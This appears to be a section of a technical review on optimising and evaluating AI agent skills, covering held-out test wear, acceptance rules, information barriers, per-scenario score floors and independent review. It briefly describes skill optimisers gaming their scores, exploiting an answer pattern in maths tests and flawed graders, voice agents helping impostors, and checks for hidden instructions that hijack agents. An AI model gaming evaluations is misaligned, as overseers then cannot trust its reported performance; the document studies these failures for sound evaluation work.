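Optimising a skill against its score can also make the skill better. *SkillBoost* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser that writes several alternative revisions in each round and keeps the best acceptable one. On SpreadsheetBench, the finished skill scored 61.1% on test tasks with one candidate per round, 77.9% with four and 80.4% with eight. The test tasks played no part in selecting revisions, so luck during selection can't explain the rise. Going from four candidates to eight used nearly twice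 as many tokens for a small gain, so the team settled on four.

### How held-out tasks wear out

Held-out tasks protect against overfitting because the optimiser has no access to them, but this protection weakens each time somebody uses the results on them to make a decision.

If a validation set consists of yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, an optimiser can find every answer in one pass by changing its answer to one question at a time and keeping the change whenever the score rises. Real skill edits are less precise and real scores are noisier, but each decision to keep or reject an edit still carries a little information about the validation tasks into the skill. SkillOpt passes on slightly more, because its record of rejected edits includes the drop in the validation score.

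Chance can also raise the recorded score over many revisions. If a skill succeeds half the time on 40 validation tasks and 32 successive revisions make no difference, an optimiser that keeps each revision with a new high score will end with a recorded score of about 66% on average. The history would show a series of accepted improvements that were all noise.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, studied this problem for data analysis in general. In their method, the analyst can query the held-out data only through a program. The program reports the training result if it roughly agrees with the held-out result, and otherwise reports the held-out result with random noise added. Each answer then reveals less about the held-out data, so the analyst can use the same data to answer many more questions.

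SkillOpt takes the simpler approach of reserving a separate test set for the final score. This works as long as nobody uses the test score to choose anything, including after the optimiser has stopped. For GPT-5.5 without an agent harness, SkillOpt's headline test scores are 87.3% on search questions, 80.7% on spreadsheets and 66.9% on maths. These match the best results from the paper's comparison of optimiser settings. The default settings gave 87.1%, 77.5% and 61.3%. If the team picked the settings by their test scores, part of the difference is probably luck. The gains would still be large at the default settings, so this affects the size of the reported gains more than their direction.

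### Evidence of fitting

The clearest picture of fitting comes from the EvoSkill v2 experiments. Huang and colleagues gave their optimiser 57 training tasks from SpreadsheetBench v2, together with the finished workbooks that served as answers, and tested every revision on another 57 tasks for validation. The agent attempted each task three times. These are the numbers of tasks that it passed in all three attempts, and in none:

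| Skill | Training: all three | Training: none | Validation: all three | Validation: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 10 | 43 | 5 | 47 |
| After the first revision | 27 | 19 | 14 | 38 |
| After the second revision | 36 | 9 | 10 | 38 |

Over two revisions, the number of reliably solved tasks rose by 26 in training and by 5 in validation. The second revision accounts for much of the gap, since it added nine in training while validation lost four. Because each task had three attempts, lucky runs can explain only a small part of this. The optimiser had learned things about the training tasks that didn't apply elsewhere.

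After one more revision, however, the skill produced the 14.4-point gain on held-out runs described earlier. A skill can badly overfit its training tasks and still help with new ones. A gap between training and validation scores shows that the training score is a poor estimate of what users will get, but it doesn't show that the skill is failing.

The gap doesn't always appear. On a set of customer-service tasks for a bank, the same optimiser raised the number of reliably solved tasks from 3 to 7 out of 19 in training and from 3 to 6 out of 20 in validation. But when it ran on the same tasks without the training answers, training scores again rose far more than validation scores.

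Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLEVOREG*, looked at what happens when revision continues for longer. They ran SkillOpt for eight epochs and compared the version with the best validation score to the last version:

| Test tasks | Version chosen by validation | Last version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 54.75% | 47.00% | −7.75 |
| Search questions | 80.46% | 80.86% | +0.39 |
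| Maths | 34.79% | 36.41% | +1.61 |

Later revisions undid part of the earlier gain on spreadsheets and made little difference on the other two sets. SkillOpt delivers the version selected using the validation set, so its users would not get the lower spreadsheet score. The comparison is evidence for keeping a validation set.

The rise in the maths score may partly reflect a pattern in the answers rather than better mathematics. In 92 of the 217 test questions, the correct answer is an option stating that a stronger result can be proved. SkillOpt's skill repeatedly advised the agent to favour this option. An agent that picked it whenever it was available would score at least 42% without doing any mathematics, which is higher than the score with any skill in the comparison. The test tasks can't expose this kind of fitting because they contain the same pattern, but the advice would fail on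 questions without it.

Nie and colleagues also built a test set that deliberately differed from the training tasks. It covered the same kinds of spreadsheet work, but more of the workbooks had several sheets, merged cells or formulas that refer to other sheets. The researchers followed one skill through 32 revisions and tested it after every epoch. Between the fourth and eighth epochs, its validation score rose from 54.2% to 59.2%, while its score on the new test set fell from 46.7% to 37.5%.

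That fall is probably exaggerated. The fourth epoch had the highest score of the eight, so luck may have raised its score, as with the best of ten equal skills. The epochs on either side of it scored 40.0% and 39.2%, and the last one was barely lower. It is safer to conclude that performance on unfamiliar workbooks stopped improving after the second or third epoch, while the skill went on to grow to almost three times the length it had then. The validation score did not track this performance. It was highest after the first epoch, when the score on unfamiliar workbooks was only 35.8%.

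SkillEvoReg, the team's remedy, adapts methods from neural network training. It hides random parts of the skill while the optimiser writes the next edits, so that new rules don't depend too closely on the wording of old ones. It merges or trims new text when a revision makes the skill much more complicated. It also generates awkward variations of solved tasks to check whether a revision has broken something. With these additions, the last spreadsheet version scored 59.25% instead of 47.00% and was less than half as long. On maths, the last version scored 30.18%, below SkillOpt's 36.41%, but this may be a point in its favour because the drop came mostly from relying less on the "stronger result" option.

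Lin and colleagues measured fitting more broadly. They subtracted the training score from the test score for three optimisers, with five models on each of four benchmarks. A negative number means that the skill did worse on the test tasks. These are the averages over the five models, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | SkillOpt | Trace2Skill | SkillBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | −5.9 | −9.8 | −0.4 |
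| Calling software tools | −5.9 | −8.8 | −0.2 |
| Maths | −16.0 | −11.6 | +0.1 |
| Simulated household tasks | −3.2 | −7.8 | +0.2 |

Individual gaps range from −0.6 to −26.7 for SkillOpt and from −3.8 to +2.5 for SkillBoost. SkillBoost's average gap is close to zero, which is a little surprising because SkillBoost selects revisions by their scores on the training tasks. That should inflate the training score at least slightly.

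A skill that does nothing would also have a gap of zero, apart from any difference in difficulty between the two sets of tasks, so the gain over no skill on the test tasks matters more. SkillBoost also did better on that measure in this comparison. On the tool-calling benchmark, SkillOpt's skills left two of the Qwen models 16.6 and 19.4 points below the same models with no skill. However, SkillOpt's validation test should usually prevent such large losses, and SkillOpt never fell below the baseline in the original SkillOpt paper, so this comparison may not have used the same set-up.

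### Which revisions to keep

The three optimisers have different rules for accepting a revision, and each team has evidence for its own.

SkillOpt keeps a revision only if it passes more validation tasks than the current skill. Yang and colleagues argue that an edit based on a convincing diagnosis can still make the agent worse, so every edit should be tested on tasks it wasn't written for. They report that validation and test scores moved together as the skills developed. But their main ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) cover only the limit on edits, the record of rejected edits and the end-of-epoch advice, so they don't measure how much the validation test contributes.

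Lin and colleagues point out that a rise in the total score can hide many newly broken tasks. If a revision repairs 30 tasks and breaks 20, the score rises by ten tasks, but 20 tasks that used to work now fail. SkillBoost therefore accepts a revision only if it repairs more tasks than it breaks and the share of newly broken tasks stays below a limit.

SkillBoost's example doesn't show why the limit is needed. The optimiser expanded a rule from 87 lines to 150, which repaired 20 tasks and broke 23. Because the score fell by three tasks, SkillBoost's first condition was enough to reject the change, and an acceptance rule like SkillOpt's would also have rejected it on those tasks.

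Their ablation has a similar weakness. When SkillBoost accepted whichever revision repaired the most failed tasks, without retesting the tasks that already worked, final scores fell by between 3.2 and 12.5 points. That is good evidence for retesting tasks that already work. It doesn't show that a limit on breakage is better than simply requiring a higher score. (Two of the scores with the full rule also differ from those in the paper's main results, by 5.5 and 13.9 points, which makes the exact losses uncertain.)

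EvoSkill v2 accepts every revision. Huang and colleagues argue that tests with a single attempt per task are too noisy to justify rejecting any. They ran SkillOpt and SkillBoost themselves and found that every rejection was decided by a difference of two tasks or fewer. For example, SkillOpt rejected revisions that passed 17, 17 and 18 of 57 validation tasks because the current skill had passed 19. In the same experiments, 4 to 12 of the 57 tasks passed in some of their three attempts and failed in others.

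Suppose that the agent has a 50% chance of passing each of eight validation tasks, and always passes or always fails the rest. A revision that changes nothing will beat the current skill 40% of the time. A revision that reliably solves two more tasks will be rejected 23% of the time, and one that reliably breaks two will be accepted about 10% of the time. The rule is better than chance, but not by enough to trust any single decision.

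A limit on new failures works even less well when there are few tasks. In the banking experiment, SkillBoost rejected a revision that passed 9 of 19 training tasks, although the current skill had passed only 5. The revision failed one task that the current skill had passed, and one task in 19 is more than the 5% allowed. With so few tasks, any new failure leads to rejection, even if it happened by chance. Huang and colleagues chose the 5% limit for this comparison, so the example is an argument against using a percentage limit on small task sets, not against SkillBoost in general.

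The noise is real, but it doesn't show that accepting every edit is better. EvoSkill v2's optimiser can review all its earlier versions and their training runs, and can undo an edit that made things worse if the harm shows up in training. It has no access to the validation results, so it can't catch an edit that helps in training but hurts elsewhere.

Huang and colleagues checked whether choosing a version by validation would have worked better than taking the last one. In four of their six runs, it would have made no difference. In one of the other two, the version chosen by validation passed 111 of the 312 held-out runs, compared with 126 for the last version. In the other, it passed one more than the last version. Six short runs are not much evidence. The spreadsheet run had three revisions, while the skill that lost 7.75 points in Nie and colleagues' experiment had gone through eight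 epochs.

None of the teams has isolated the effect of the acceptance rule by running one optimiser on the same tasks and changing only that rule. EvoSkill v2 differs from its rivals in several other ways. Its optimiser can run programs to check a diagnosis, keeps a record of its earlier work, and is given three attempts at every task to examine. Any of these could explain its better results.

Each system also wins in its inventors' own paper. SkillOpt beat the first version of EvoSkill on every benchmark where SkillOpt's inventors compared the two. SkillBoost beat SkillOpt on spreadsheets with all five models, by 2.1 to 12.1 points. EvoSkill v2 then beat both on SpreadsheetBench v2, by 7.7 points over the stronger one. SkillOpt and SkillBoost finished almost level in that comparison, which neither system's inventors ran, with 102 and 101 successful runs out of 312. When Huang and colleagues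 told the optimisers only whether each training attempt had passed, SkillOpt reached 107 and EvoSkill v2 105, so EvoSkill v2's lead depended on how much detail it received.

The rule for accepting revisions should suit the amount of data. A validation test is worth having in a run with many revisions, because damage can build up unnoticed. More tasks or more attempts per task make the test less noisy. With only 20 validation tasks and one attempt at each, a difference of one or two tasks is no reason to prefer either version. These rules only govern revisions during optimisation, so the finished skill still has to reach a minimum score before release.

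### What an information barrier protects

An optimiser with access to the held-out answers could copy them into the skill. If it controlled how the tasks were divided, it could raise its score by moving the difficult ones out of the test. An information barrier prevents this by keeping such material from whoever writes the skill.

EvoSkill v2's barrier keeps the held-out tasks, their scores and the grader's code from the optimiser. A separate agent prepares the list of training, validation and test tasks, and the system freezes the list before anyone writes the first skill. The program that runs the experiment enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the optimiser following instructions. The team also checked by hand that the separate agent had put all the material in the right place.

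In SpreadsheetBench v2, up to ten tasks share one finished workbook. If those tasks were split between the training and test sets, the optimiser would have the test answers without breaking any rule, so Huang and colleagues put all tasks that share a workbook into the same set.

The barrier doesn't need to cover the training answers, and hiding them can weaken the skill. EvoSkill v2's skill passed 21 more of the 312 held-out runs when the optimiser could see those answers than when it couldn't. An optimiser that can compare a wrong workbook with the right one is more likely to find what went wrong.

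CoEvoSkills, the method whose skills lost their advantage on the VISE variants, hides the content of the real tests but is designed to use their results. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoEvoSkills* that the method can run those tests up to five times while revising a skill. It learns each time whether the work passed, stops at the first pass, and otherwise keeps the version with the highest score. If every version had a 30% chance of passing, at least one of five would pass 83% of the time, but the saved version would still have only a 30% chance on the next run. Because the method uses the hidden tests to choose which version to keep, a score from them no longer counts as a held-out result.

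Even a complete barrier does not fix a flawed verifier, such as the spreadsheet grader that never recalculated formulas. If work that uses a certain shortcut keeps passing, the optimiser can learn the shortcut from the scores alone.

In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) did something close to optimising the verifier as well. They started with human-written skills for checking an agent's work and let the system add more based on its failures. The additions improved results on held-out tasks by 6.8 points on one benchmark and 3.7 on another. But the feedback about failures came from the benchmarks' own graders, so a flaw in a grader could be carried into the checking skills.

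Someone outside the optimisation loop has to check the verifier before optimisation starts. Huang and colleagues give this as one reason why the user, rather than an agent, supplies the grader. Reading the finished skill also helps. The skills SkillOpt produces are short enough to read in a few minutes, and someone who knows spreadsheets would probably question a rule that replaces formulas with plain numbers.

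## Averages that hide failures, and minimum scores for each scenario

Suppose that without a skill, an agent succeeds 75% of the time in each of the ten scenarios the skill covers. With the skill, it succeeds 95% of the time in nine scenarios and 10% of the time in the tenth. The average is then (9 × 95 + 10) / 10 = 86.5%, so the skill raises it by 11.5 points. An evaluator could report that figure after testing every scenario, counting every run and using a good verifier. But for anyone who works mainly in the tenth scenario, installing the skill would lower the agent's success rate there by 65 points.

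One safeguard is to set a minimum score for each scenario and reject any skill that falls below the minimum in even one, however high its average is.

### Losses inside an average gain

The first version of SkillsBench reported an average gain of 16.2 points over 84 tasks. The average was positive in all 11 fields:

| Field | No skill | Curated skill | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 34.2% | 86.1% | 51.9 |
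| Manufacturing | 1.0% | 42.9% | 41.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 20.8% | 44.0% | 23.2 |
| Natural science | 23.1% | 44.9% | 21.9 |
| Energy | 29.5% | 47.5% | 17.9 |
| Office work | 24.7% | 42.5% | 17.8 |
| Finance | 12.5% | 27.6% | 15.1 |
| Media production | 23.8% | 37.6% | 13.9 |
| Robotics | 20.0% | 27.0% | 7.0 |
| Mathematics | 41.3% | 47.3% | 6.0 |
| Software engineering | 34.4% | 38.9% | 4.5 |

The effect of skills varied far more between individual tasks than between fields. In the first SkillsBench results, skills raised the score by 85.7 points on a task about counting coins in a Mario game and lowered it by 39.3 points on one about merging taxonomies. Scores fell on 16 of the 84 tasks.

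*SkillsBench Review* identifies the two healthcare tasks as converting laboratory units and analysing protein expression. They have little influence on the overall gain when every task counts equally. If every field counted equally instead, the overall gain would be 20.1 points, and leaving out these two tasks would lower it by 3.2 points, to 16.9.

Some of the losses may be due to chance. Each task had about 35 runs with skills and 35 without, so the standard error on a difference could be as high as 12 points. The 39.3-point loss is too large for chance to explain, but the next three were between 11 and 15 points and could be due to chance. In the latest release, the largest loss is 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, which could easily be chance.

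Every SkillsBench task also comes with its own skills, so these losses don't show one skill helping in nine scenarios and failing in a tenth. SkillLearnBench provides a closer example, with automatically written skills that worked on some instances of a task and failed on others.

Running the same evaluation twice helps separate lasting losses from luck. Liu and colleagues did this in their VISE experiments, using the original SkillsBench tasks. Self-Refine's skills earned an average reward of 60.4 the first time and 60.5 the second, and the number of tasks with full reward was 50 both times. But the averages don't show that nine tasks lost full reward in the second evaluation and nine others gained it.

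For two other methods, they compared each task with a run without the skill in both evaluations:

| | SkillEvolver (81 tasks) | CoEvoSkills (85 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain, first and second evaluation | 25.6 and 25.0 | 10.2 and 10.0 |
| Tasks that did better with the skill | 27 and 26 | 17 and 18 |
| Tasks that did worse with the skill | 6 and 3 | 9 and 10 |
| Tasks that did worse both times | 0 | 6 |

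None of SkillEvolver's losses recurred, so they look like ordinary variation. CoEvoSkills' losses are more worrying because six tasks did worse both times, when only about one would have if the losses had fallen at random. No task switched between doing better and doing worse. The skills for those six tasks probably do harm, which the steady average gain of 10 points hides.

Publishing the result for every task lets readers find such cases. Dong and colleagues require this for SkillBuffBench so that tasks on which skills do harm stay visible. The benchmark has only four tasks so far and no results, so the rule hasn't yet had any effect.

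### Absolute floors, relative floors and vetoes

A table of results still leaves someone to decide whether the skill is acceptable. A scenario-level floor is a rule for that decision. Let sᵢ be the success rate with the skill in scenario i, and fᵢ the minimum for that scenario. The rule is

accept only if sᵢ ≥ fᵢ for every scenario i

This is an absolute floor. With a floor of 60%, the skill in the opening example fails because it scores 10% in one scenario, however much it improves in the other nine.

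A relative floor compares the skill with the same agent without it. If bᵢ is the success rate without the skill and t is the largest loss the evaluator will tolerate, the rule becomes

accept only if sᵢ − bᵢ ≥ −t for every scenario i

An absolute floor and a relative floor can give opposite results. If an agent succeeds in a hard scenario 10% of the time alone and 40% with the skill, the skill fails an absolute floor of 60% even though it quadruples the success rate. In an easy scenario, the skill might lower success from 98% to 70%, which passes the absolute floor but fails a relative floor that allows a loss of 10 points. An absolute floor suits someone deciding whether to rely on the agent at all, and a relative floor suits someone who will use the agent anyway and is deciding whether to install the skill.

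A veto depends on individual runs rather than a success rate. The evaluator lists serious harms in advance, such as deleting customer records without permission, and rejects the skill if one occurs in any run.

A voice agent's overall success rate can hide serious failures. In *Inquesto Score*, Baali and Raj (2026) propose a test for agents that talk to customers on the phone. They tested 13 configurations of a billing agent on 306 simulated calls each. The score is the percentage of calls in which the caller achieves a legitimate goal and nothing goes badly wrong. In nine of the calls, an impostor tries to get into someone else's account, so an agent that gave in to every impostor would lose less than three percentage points.

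Only two of the 13 configurations, both using Claude models, had no failures in the most serious category, which includes helping an impostor and changing an account without checking who is calling. They ranked sixth and joint tenth by overall score, while a configuration using Qwen2.5-32B ranked joint fourth despite 80 failures in that category. For each Claude model, more than half of the failed calls failed only because of timing, such as a slow reply. Vetoing every configuration with a failure in the most serious category would have left only the two Claude configurations, and a buyer going by overall score would have chosen neither.

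The same idea can apply within a single run. In one SkillBuffBench task, the agent must identify a crystal from its X-ray diffraction pattern and work out the dimensions of its repeating unit. Half the score depends on how well the calculated pattern fits the data and half on the dimensions. But if the agent names the wrong crystal structure, the whole score is zero. Without this condition, a wrong structure that fit the data well could earn up to half marks.

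### Other ways to combine scenarios

These are the results of combining the ten scenarios in the opening example in different ways:

| Method | Score with the skill | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.5% | 75% |
| Weighted average, bad scenario is 2% of use | 93.3% | 75% |
| Weighted average, bad scenario is 30% of use | 69.5% | 75% |
| Geometric mean | 75.8% | 75% |
| Worst scenario | 10% | 75% |

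A weighted average counts each scenario by how often it occurs, and it gives the best estimate of overall success when the weights are right. The skill in the example raises overall success as long as the bad scenario makes up less than 23.5% of use. The geometric mean multiplies the ten rates and takes the tenth root, so a low rate lowers it more than it lowers a plain average. But neither the geometric mean, 75.8%, nor the plain average, 86.5%, reveals the failing scenario.

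Baali and Raj measured how much this choice matters for their voice agents. They calculated separate pass rates for standard calls with clear audio, calls with poor audio, calls with identity checks, and the group of speakers with the lowest pass rate. For a typical configuration, replacing the overall score with the average of these four rates would lower it by 0.6 points. The geometric mean would lower it by 1.6 points and the minimum by 6.9. They reported the four rates next to the overall score and didn't combine them. The four sets of calls overlap and aren't scenarios in the sense used here, so a skill's score could change by quite different amounts.

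Machine-learning researchers have long used the lowest score across groups, which they call worst-group accuracy. A standard example is a program that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and land birds. If nearly all the waterbirds in its training photographs are on water, it may learn to recognise the water. Its average accuracy stays high on similar photographs, but it fails on waterbirds standing on land. Researchers therefore report accuracy separately for each combination of bird and background and look at the lowest figure. Some train the program to reduce its error on whichever group is doing worst. Baali and Raj take the same approach with groups of speakers. For one configuration, the worst group's pass rate was 15.3 points below that of the reference voice.

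Setting a minimum score for each scenario applies the same idea to skills, with scenarios in place of groups. If every scenario has the same minimum, it is enough to check whether the lowest-scoring scenario reaches it. Different minimums are useful when failure matters more in some scenarios than in others.

The worst score is also more affected by luck than an average. Suppose a skill succeeds 80% of the time in all ten scenarios. The lowest score will average about 66% with 20 runs per scenario, and about 51% with five. This is the reverse of the optimiser's problem, where the best of ten equal skills looks better than it is.

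### How many runs a floor needs

A minimum score for each scenario can reject a good skill when each scenario is run only a few times. For example, if the minimum is 60% and each scenario is run five times, a skill needs at least three successes to pass a scenario. A skill that succeeds 80% of the time in every scenario will do that 94.2% of the time. If it has to pass all ten scenarios, its chance is 0.942¹⁰, or about 55%.

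More runs reduce the problem. The last column below is for a skill that the floor ought to reject, with nine scenarios at 80% and one at 40%:

| Runs per scenario | Total runs | Chance of accepting the good skill | Chance of accepting the bad skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 55% | 19% |
| 10 | 100 | 72% | 12% |
| 20 | 200 | 90% | 5% |

A relative floor needs even more runs, because luck affects the results both with and without the skill. Suppose a skill makes no difference to an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, and the evaluator makes 20 runs with it and 20 without it in each of ten scenarios. The skill has less than a 1% chance of passing if the rule allows no measured loss in any scenario, and about a 68% chance if it allows losses of up to 20 points. A skill with the 65-point loss in the opening example would still almost certainly fail under the 20-point rule.

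Evaluators can allow for luck by using a confidence interval, a range of success rates that fit the observed results reasonably well, but they have to choose which end to compare with the floor. If they accept a skill only when the lower end of a 95% interval is above the 60% floor, each scenario needs at least 17 successes in 20 runs. The good skill then passes all ten scenarios in about one test in 7,000. With 100 runs per scenario, or 1,000 in total, its chance of passing all ten would be about 94%.

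If they instead reject a skill only when the upper end is below 60%, the good skill is almost certain to pass, but a scenario with a true rate of 40% is rejected only 42% of the time with 20 runs. This rule catches severe failures but misses many moderate ones, so it makes sense where users can easily undo a mistake. Where failures would do serious harm, it makes more sense to require the lower end to reach 60%.

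A second stage can save runs, as long as it doesn't retest only the scenarios that failed. Suppose the evaluator runs each scenario five times, adds 15 more runs wherever fewer than three succeed, and then judges those scenarios on all 20. The good skill passes 96% of the time and needs only 59 runs on average. But the bad skill's chance of passing also rises, from 19% to 32%, because its weak scenario gets two chances to pass and isn't retested if it passes the first time by luck.

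A fairer version settles only the clearest cases early. A skill passes a scenario if all of its first five runs succeed and fails if none do. Otherwise, it gets 15 more runs. This is about as accurate as making 20 runs in every scenario, but a good skill needs about 150 runs in total instead of 200.

The cost depends heavily on the model. At the average cost per run recorded by SkillsBench, 200 runs with a skill and 200 without would cost about $74 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, $680 for GPT-5.5 and $7,300 for Claude Opus 4.8.

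Vetoes can miss rare harms when the sample is small. If an agent causes serious harm in 1% of runs, a test of 20 runs has only an 18% chance of including one of them. Even 200 clean runs are consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Evaluators looking for rare harms should therefore create conditions that make them more likely, for example by telling the agent to clean up a folder that also contains files it must keep.

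### Evidence on whether floors help

No study seems to have tested whether setting minimum scores for each scenario leads to better decisions about skills. The argument for them relies on arithmetic and on examples such as the six CoEvoSkills tasks. A direct test would accept some skills from a large set by their averages and others by minimum scores, then measure on fresh runs which group did less harm and how many useful skills each rule rejected.

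The closest evidence comes from *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital work. A run passes if its overall score is at least 85% and no part of the scoring guide gets less than 3. Removing that minimum would have let only five more runs pass, raising the pass rate from 31.72% to 32.06%. Raising it from 3 to 4 would have lowered the pass rate to 28.78%. The agents' ranking would barely have changed either way.

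So a minimum may add little when the required average is already high. How little depends on the number of parts. If n equally weighted scenarios must average at least A, the lowest possible rate in any one of them is

1 − n × (1 − A), or zero if that is negative

With three scenarios and a required average of 85%, no scenario can score below 55%. With ten, one could score zero. *EverydayBench* also applies its minimum to parts of one piece of work, which probably tend to be good or bad together. A skill's scenarios can involve quite different jobs, so one bad result among good ones is probably more likely.

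### Leaving out or merging hard scenarios

A minimum score for each scenario gives authors a strong reason to leave out a scenario they expect to fail. Averaging also gives them a reason, since dropping the tenth scenario in the opening example raises the average from 86.5% to 95%, but with a minimum score the same omission turns a rejection into an acceptance.

Authors can get the same effect by merging scenarios. If they combine the 10% scenario and two of the 95% scenarios into one broad scenario, with equal numbers of runs from each, its success rate is 66.7%, which passes a floor of 60%. Floors also make a skill more likely to fail when it is tested on more scenarios. The good skill passes ten scenarios with 20 runs each about 90% of the time, but it would pass 30 such scenarios only 74% of the time. Raising that to about 90% would take 30 runs per scenario, or 900 in total.

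The main remedy is for someone other than the author to list the scenarios before testing begins and adjust the number of runs to the length of the list. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a balanced list includes routine work, difficult tasks, requests at or beyond the edge of the agent's job, conflicting instructions, outdated data, failed tools and attempts to make the agent do something prohibited. For example, a payment agent should complete an ordinary transfer but stop and ask for approval when the amount exceeds its authority.

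The same framework calls for a coverage record, which lists the conditions and actions that evaluators tested and those they did not. The record should be more detailed than a list of tasks because, as Tan and colleagues note, an agent can pass a task without exercising every behaviour documented in the skill.

Leaving out a scenario is sometimes right, as long as the skill's description excludes it too. In the opening example, excluding the tenth scenario would return its score to 75% and raise the overall average to 93%, which is better than either installing the original skill or rejecting it. The evaluator should still test the tenth scenario to check that agents don't open the skill there.

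### Where to set the minimum

Any exact threshold looks arbitrary, since a skill at 61% is hardly different from one at 59%. The choice of threshold can also change the result for many skills. At Alibaba Cloud, raising the required test coverage from 80% to 90% would have reduced the number of skills that passed their first assessment from 100 to 81. A minimum success rate would have the same problem.

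The threshold for failure can also change which system looks best. In Baali and Raj's test, a call fails if it contains a functional failure, such as a reply that takes more than three seconds. If only more serious failures counted, the average score would be 24.5 points higher. Baali and Raj say that the order of the agents is stable when the threshold moves, but by their own figures Claude Sonnet 4.6 rises from joint tenth to second, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from sixth to first.

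Evaluators can make the choice less arbitrary by basing it on what failure costs. Suppose each success saves $30 of work and each failure costs $60 to find and repair. Using the agent is worthwhile if its success rate is at least

cost of a failure / (value of a success + cost of a failure) = 60 / (30 + 60) = 67%

If a failure cost only $5, the minimum would be 14%. These estimates are rough, but people can argue about them more usefully than about a round number. Dong and colleagues ask the expert who contributes each task to set its pass mark at the lowest quality a practitioner would accept, and to fix it before any run so that nobody can choose a mark to suit a favoured skill's results.

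A skill that narrowly misses the minimum also doesn't have to be rejected. Si and colleagues report that Alibaba Cloud gives skill authors a list of what to fix, with a median of four recommendations per skill, and that authors can document an explicit exception. For a minimum score, the equivalent would be to repair the skill for the failing scenario and retest it on new tasks. SkillsBench similarly diagnoses tasks on which skills lowered scores, and recommends that skill authors mark optional steps, state when the skill doesn't apply, and explain what to do if a tool breaks.

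### Rare scenarios

Rejecting a skill because of one rare scenario can be wasteful. If the tenth scenario in the opening example makes up 1% of use, the skill raises overall success by about 19 points, and the losses in that scenario take away less than one point. A strict minimum score for each scenario would still reject the skill, and the whole gain would be lost.

A weighted average handles this case better if someone knows how common each scenario is. For benchmarks, *SkillsBench Review* suggests asking contributors to estimate this and checking their estimates against job advertisements or surveys of how people work.

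Even if scenarios are weighted accurately by how often they occur across all users, a scenario that is rare overall may be routine for some users. For example, a skill for installing cloud applications might fail only for customers without a private network. If they are 1% of customers, the average hardly changes, even though the skill may fail for them every time. The evaluator could accept the skill with a clear warning for this group, or exclude the scenario from the skill's description.

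A failure's rarity is a weaker reason to accept it when the harm is serious. Suppose a skill saves $30 per use, but in one use out of 1,000 it leads the agent to destroy data worth $50,000. The expected loss is $50 per use, so the skill costs more than it saves even though it works 99.9% of the time.

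## Independent review of skills

A minimum score is only as trustworthy as the people who choose the scenarios, run the tests and read the results. When the skill's author does all of this, doubtful cases are decided by someone who wants the skill to pass. An independent review is done by a person or system that did not write or optimise the skill and gains nothing if it passes. Few reviews fully meet that definition. A reviewer can judge the results independently but still rely on tests and runs that the author supplied.

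### The parts of independence

Independence has six parts, and each prevents a different distortion:

| Question | Independent arrangement | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the skill? | Someone who has not seen the test tasks | Instructions fitted to those tasks |
| Who writes the tests? | Someone other than the skill's author | Easy scenarios and checks that miss the skill's weak points |
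| Who runs the tests? | Someone who keeps every run | Dropped failures, extra retries and convenient stopping points |
| Who judges the results? | Someone with no part in the skill | Generous readings of borderline work |
| Who knows which version is which? | Nobody who is judging | Favouring the version that ought to be better |
| Who gains from a pass? | Nobody who is testing or judging | Pressure to settle every doubt in the skill's favour |

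Suppose a company asks a consultant whether its sales-report skill works. The consultant compares 20 pairs of monthly reports without knowing which ones came from an agent with the skill. But the skill's author chose the 20 months and left out those with refunds, which the skill handles badly. The consultant therefore reaches the wrong conclusion, even though the review was honest and blind.

### Judging without knowing which is which

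Anthropic's tool for writing and testing skills includes a blind comparison. According to Anthropic's *Blind Comparator Agent*, the instruction file for this step, an agent receives two outputs labelled A and B, isn't told which skill produced which, and chooses the one that does the task better. Anthropic suggests using it to compare two versions of a skill, or outputs produced with and without a skill.

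Anthropic's *Skill Creator* also describes separate agents for running the skill on test prompts, grading the results against stated expectations, and proposing improvements after the comparison. The skill's author still writes the test prompts and describes what a good result looks like, so the tool does not prevent the author from testing only easy cases.

Blinding also fails if the output reveals its origin. For example, reviewers can recognise the reports from a skill that puts a company's standard headings on every report. A comparison also shows only which output is better, so one of two sales reports still wins even if both have the wrong total.

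*SkillsBench Review* proposes human review of work that no program can check. An expert or a panel compares two outputs without knowing which came from an agent with the skill, and the skill's score is the share of comparisons it wins. The paper also suggests using model judges for most of the scoring, with occasional expert comparisons to detect when the judges' scores have drifted from professional opinion.

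### Google's separate grader

Google has a rule that whatever proposes a fix must not grade it. *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* (Melnyk and Dai, 2026) describes how this works in a skill that developers install to test and improve their own agents. A coding agent proposes changes, the developer approves them, and a separate Google service scores the results.

The main example is a travel-planning agent that sometimes ignored changes of plan. The coding agent chose the measures, wrote a scoring guide for this fault, and had a simulator produce 25 conversations in which a customer revises a trip. The grading service found that the travel agent had ignored the revision in 21% of the cases, or four conversations. The coding agent then proposed three extra sentences for the travel agent's instructions, and the rate was 5% in a second round of the same evaluation.

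The grader was separate, but the coding agent that proposed the fix had also chosen what to measure and how, so it could write a fix that matched its own scoring guide. In this case the guide measured something customers want, so the improvement is probably real, though with only four failures, luck could account for part of the drop. In a second example, a bug-tracking agent did its work correctly but did not list the tools it had used. A new instruction to end every reply with such a list raised compliance from 0% to 96%. The increase shows that the agent followed the instruction, but it is little evidence of whether anyone was better served.

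Melnyk and Dai argue that an optimiser that grades itself will learn to game its score. They don't compare self-grading with separate grading, so their post shows what Google does but not how well it works. They also advise developers to trust the change in score between two rounds more than either score, because the graders are also models.

### NVIDIA's three tiers

NVIDIA puts its skills through three tiers of checks before publishing them:

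1. Programs check the files for structural errors, leaked passwords, personal data, licence problems and hidden instructions that could hijack an agent.
2. A comparison of meanings looks for repeated guidance within the skill and for overlap with other skills in the catalogue.
3. An agent attempts a set of tasks with and without the skill.

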